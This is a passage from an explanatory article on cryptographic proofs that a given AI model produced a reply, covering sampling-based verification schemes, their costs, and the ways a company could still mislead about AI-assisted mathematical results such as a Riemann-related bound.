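Song regards this as the fundamental weakness of the approach, because the proof covers a stand-in for the product. One remedy, used in Solberg's system, is to require the provider to serve the whole-number model itself, so that the proof always matches the reply. Accuracy fell little on two Qwen3 models, with scores staying within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the text, and customers would have to accept a slightly different model.

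Another remedy is to check only part of the real calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of its calculation and then reveals randomly chosen entries. The method cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds on models including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

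Song's design also checks random samples, allows for ordinary rounding and keeps the weights hidden. If a provider cheats on at least half of the calculation, each sample has at most a 50% chance of missing the cheating, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would almost certainly fail. But these default settings tolerate cheating on 49% of the work, and tightening the limit to 10% takes more than six times as many samples. Song, an independent researcher, has run the full method at its intended strength only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is far from ready for a frontier model.

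### What could a proof show about a discovery?

Anthropic has said that an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Mathematicians had to take Anthropic's word for how Claude found the argument.

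If Anthropic had published a fingerprint of that version and could prove which replies came from it, outsiders could confirm that the version gives this argument in response to this prompt. They could also read the prompt, and if it only stated the problem, they would know that nobody had added a hint. This would be evidence about how the argument was produced, which Lean can't provide. It would not show whether the argument is correct, because the same check would pass if the model had produced a false proof.

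The proof would have to cover every token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after the text so far. A mathematician could write an entire argument by hand, give it to the model and obtain a valid proof that covers only the model's next token, such as "QED".

The date of the fingerprint matters too. A company could solve a problem with a great deal of human help, train a model on the solution and then publish that model's fingerprint. The model would recite the answer when asked the bare question, and the proof would be valid. Outsiders could rule this out if the company had published the fingerprint before anyone solved the problem, but they still would not learn what earlier material had gone into training. Tristan Buckmaster, for example, could not use such a proof to find out whether OpenAI's model had learned from his drafts.

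The proof also wouldn't show how many attempts had failed, because the company could attach a proof only to the one that succeeded. FlashProve makes hiding failures slightly harder because its model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but the company could still try 200 wordings of the prompt.

Outsiders could prevent this by setting the conditions in advance. They might choose 20 unsolved problems, fix the wording and require a proven reply to each within a week, counting any missing reply as a failure. Solberg's system would also let them influence the random choices the model makes while writing, so the company couldn't keep rerunning the model until it produced a good reply. The public would get an honest success rate for a model nobody outside the company had seen. But the company would have to agree to the test, and no proof can reveal the failures behind results it has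 already announced.

Long research projects are also far beyond the present system. OpenAI's agents produced around 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. At 110 tokens per second, proving all of them would take one H100 about 37 years, or 1,000 H100s about two weeks, and the proofs would fill about 2.4 petabytes. Even these estimates assume that the model is no more demanding than Llama 4 Maverick and that its working notes fit within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI could instead prove only the last step, in which a model writes up the finished argument. But the prompt for that step would contain the agents' earlier work, and readers would have to see it to know whether a person had supplied the key idea.
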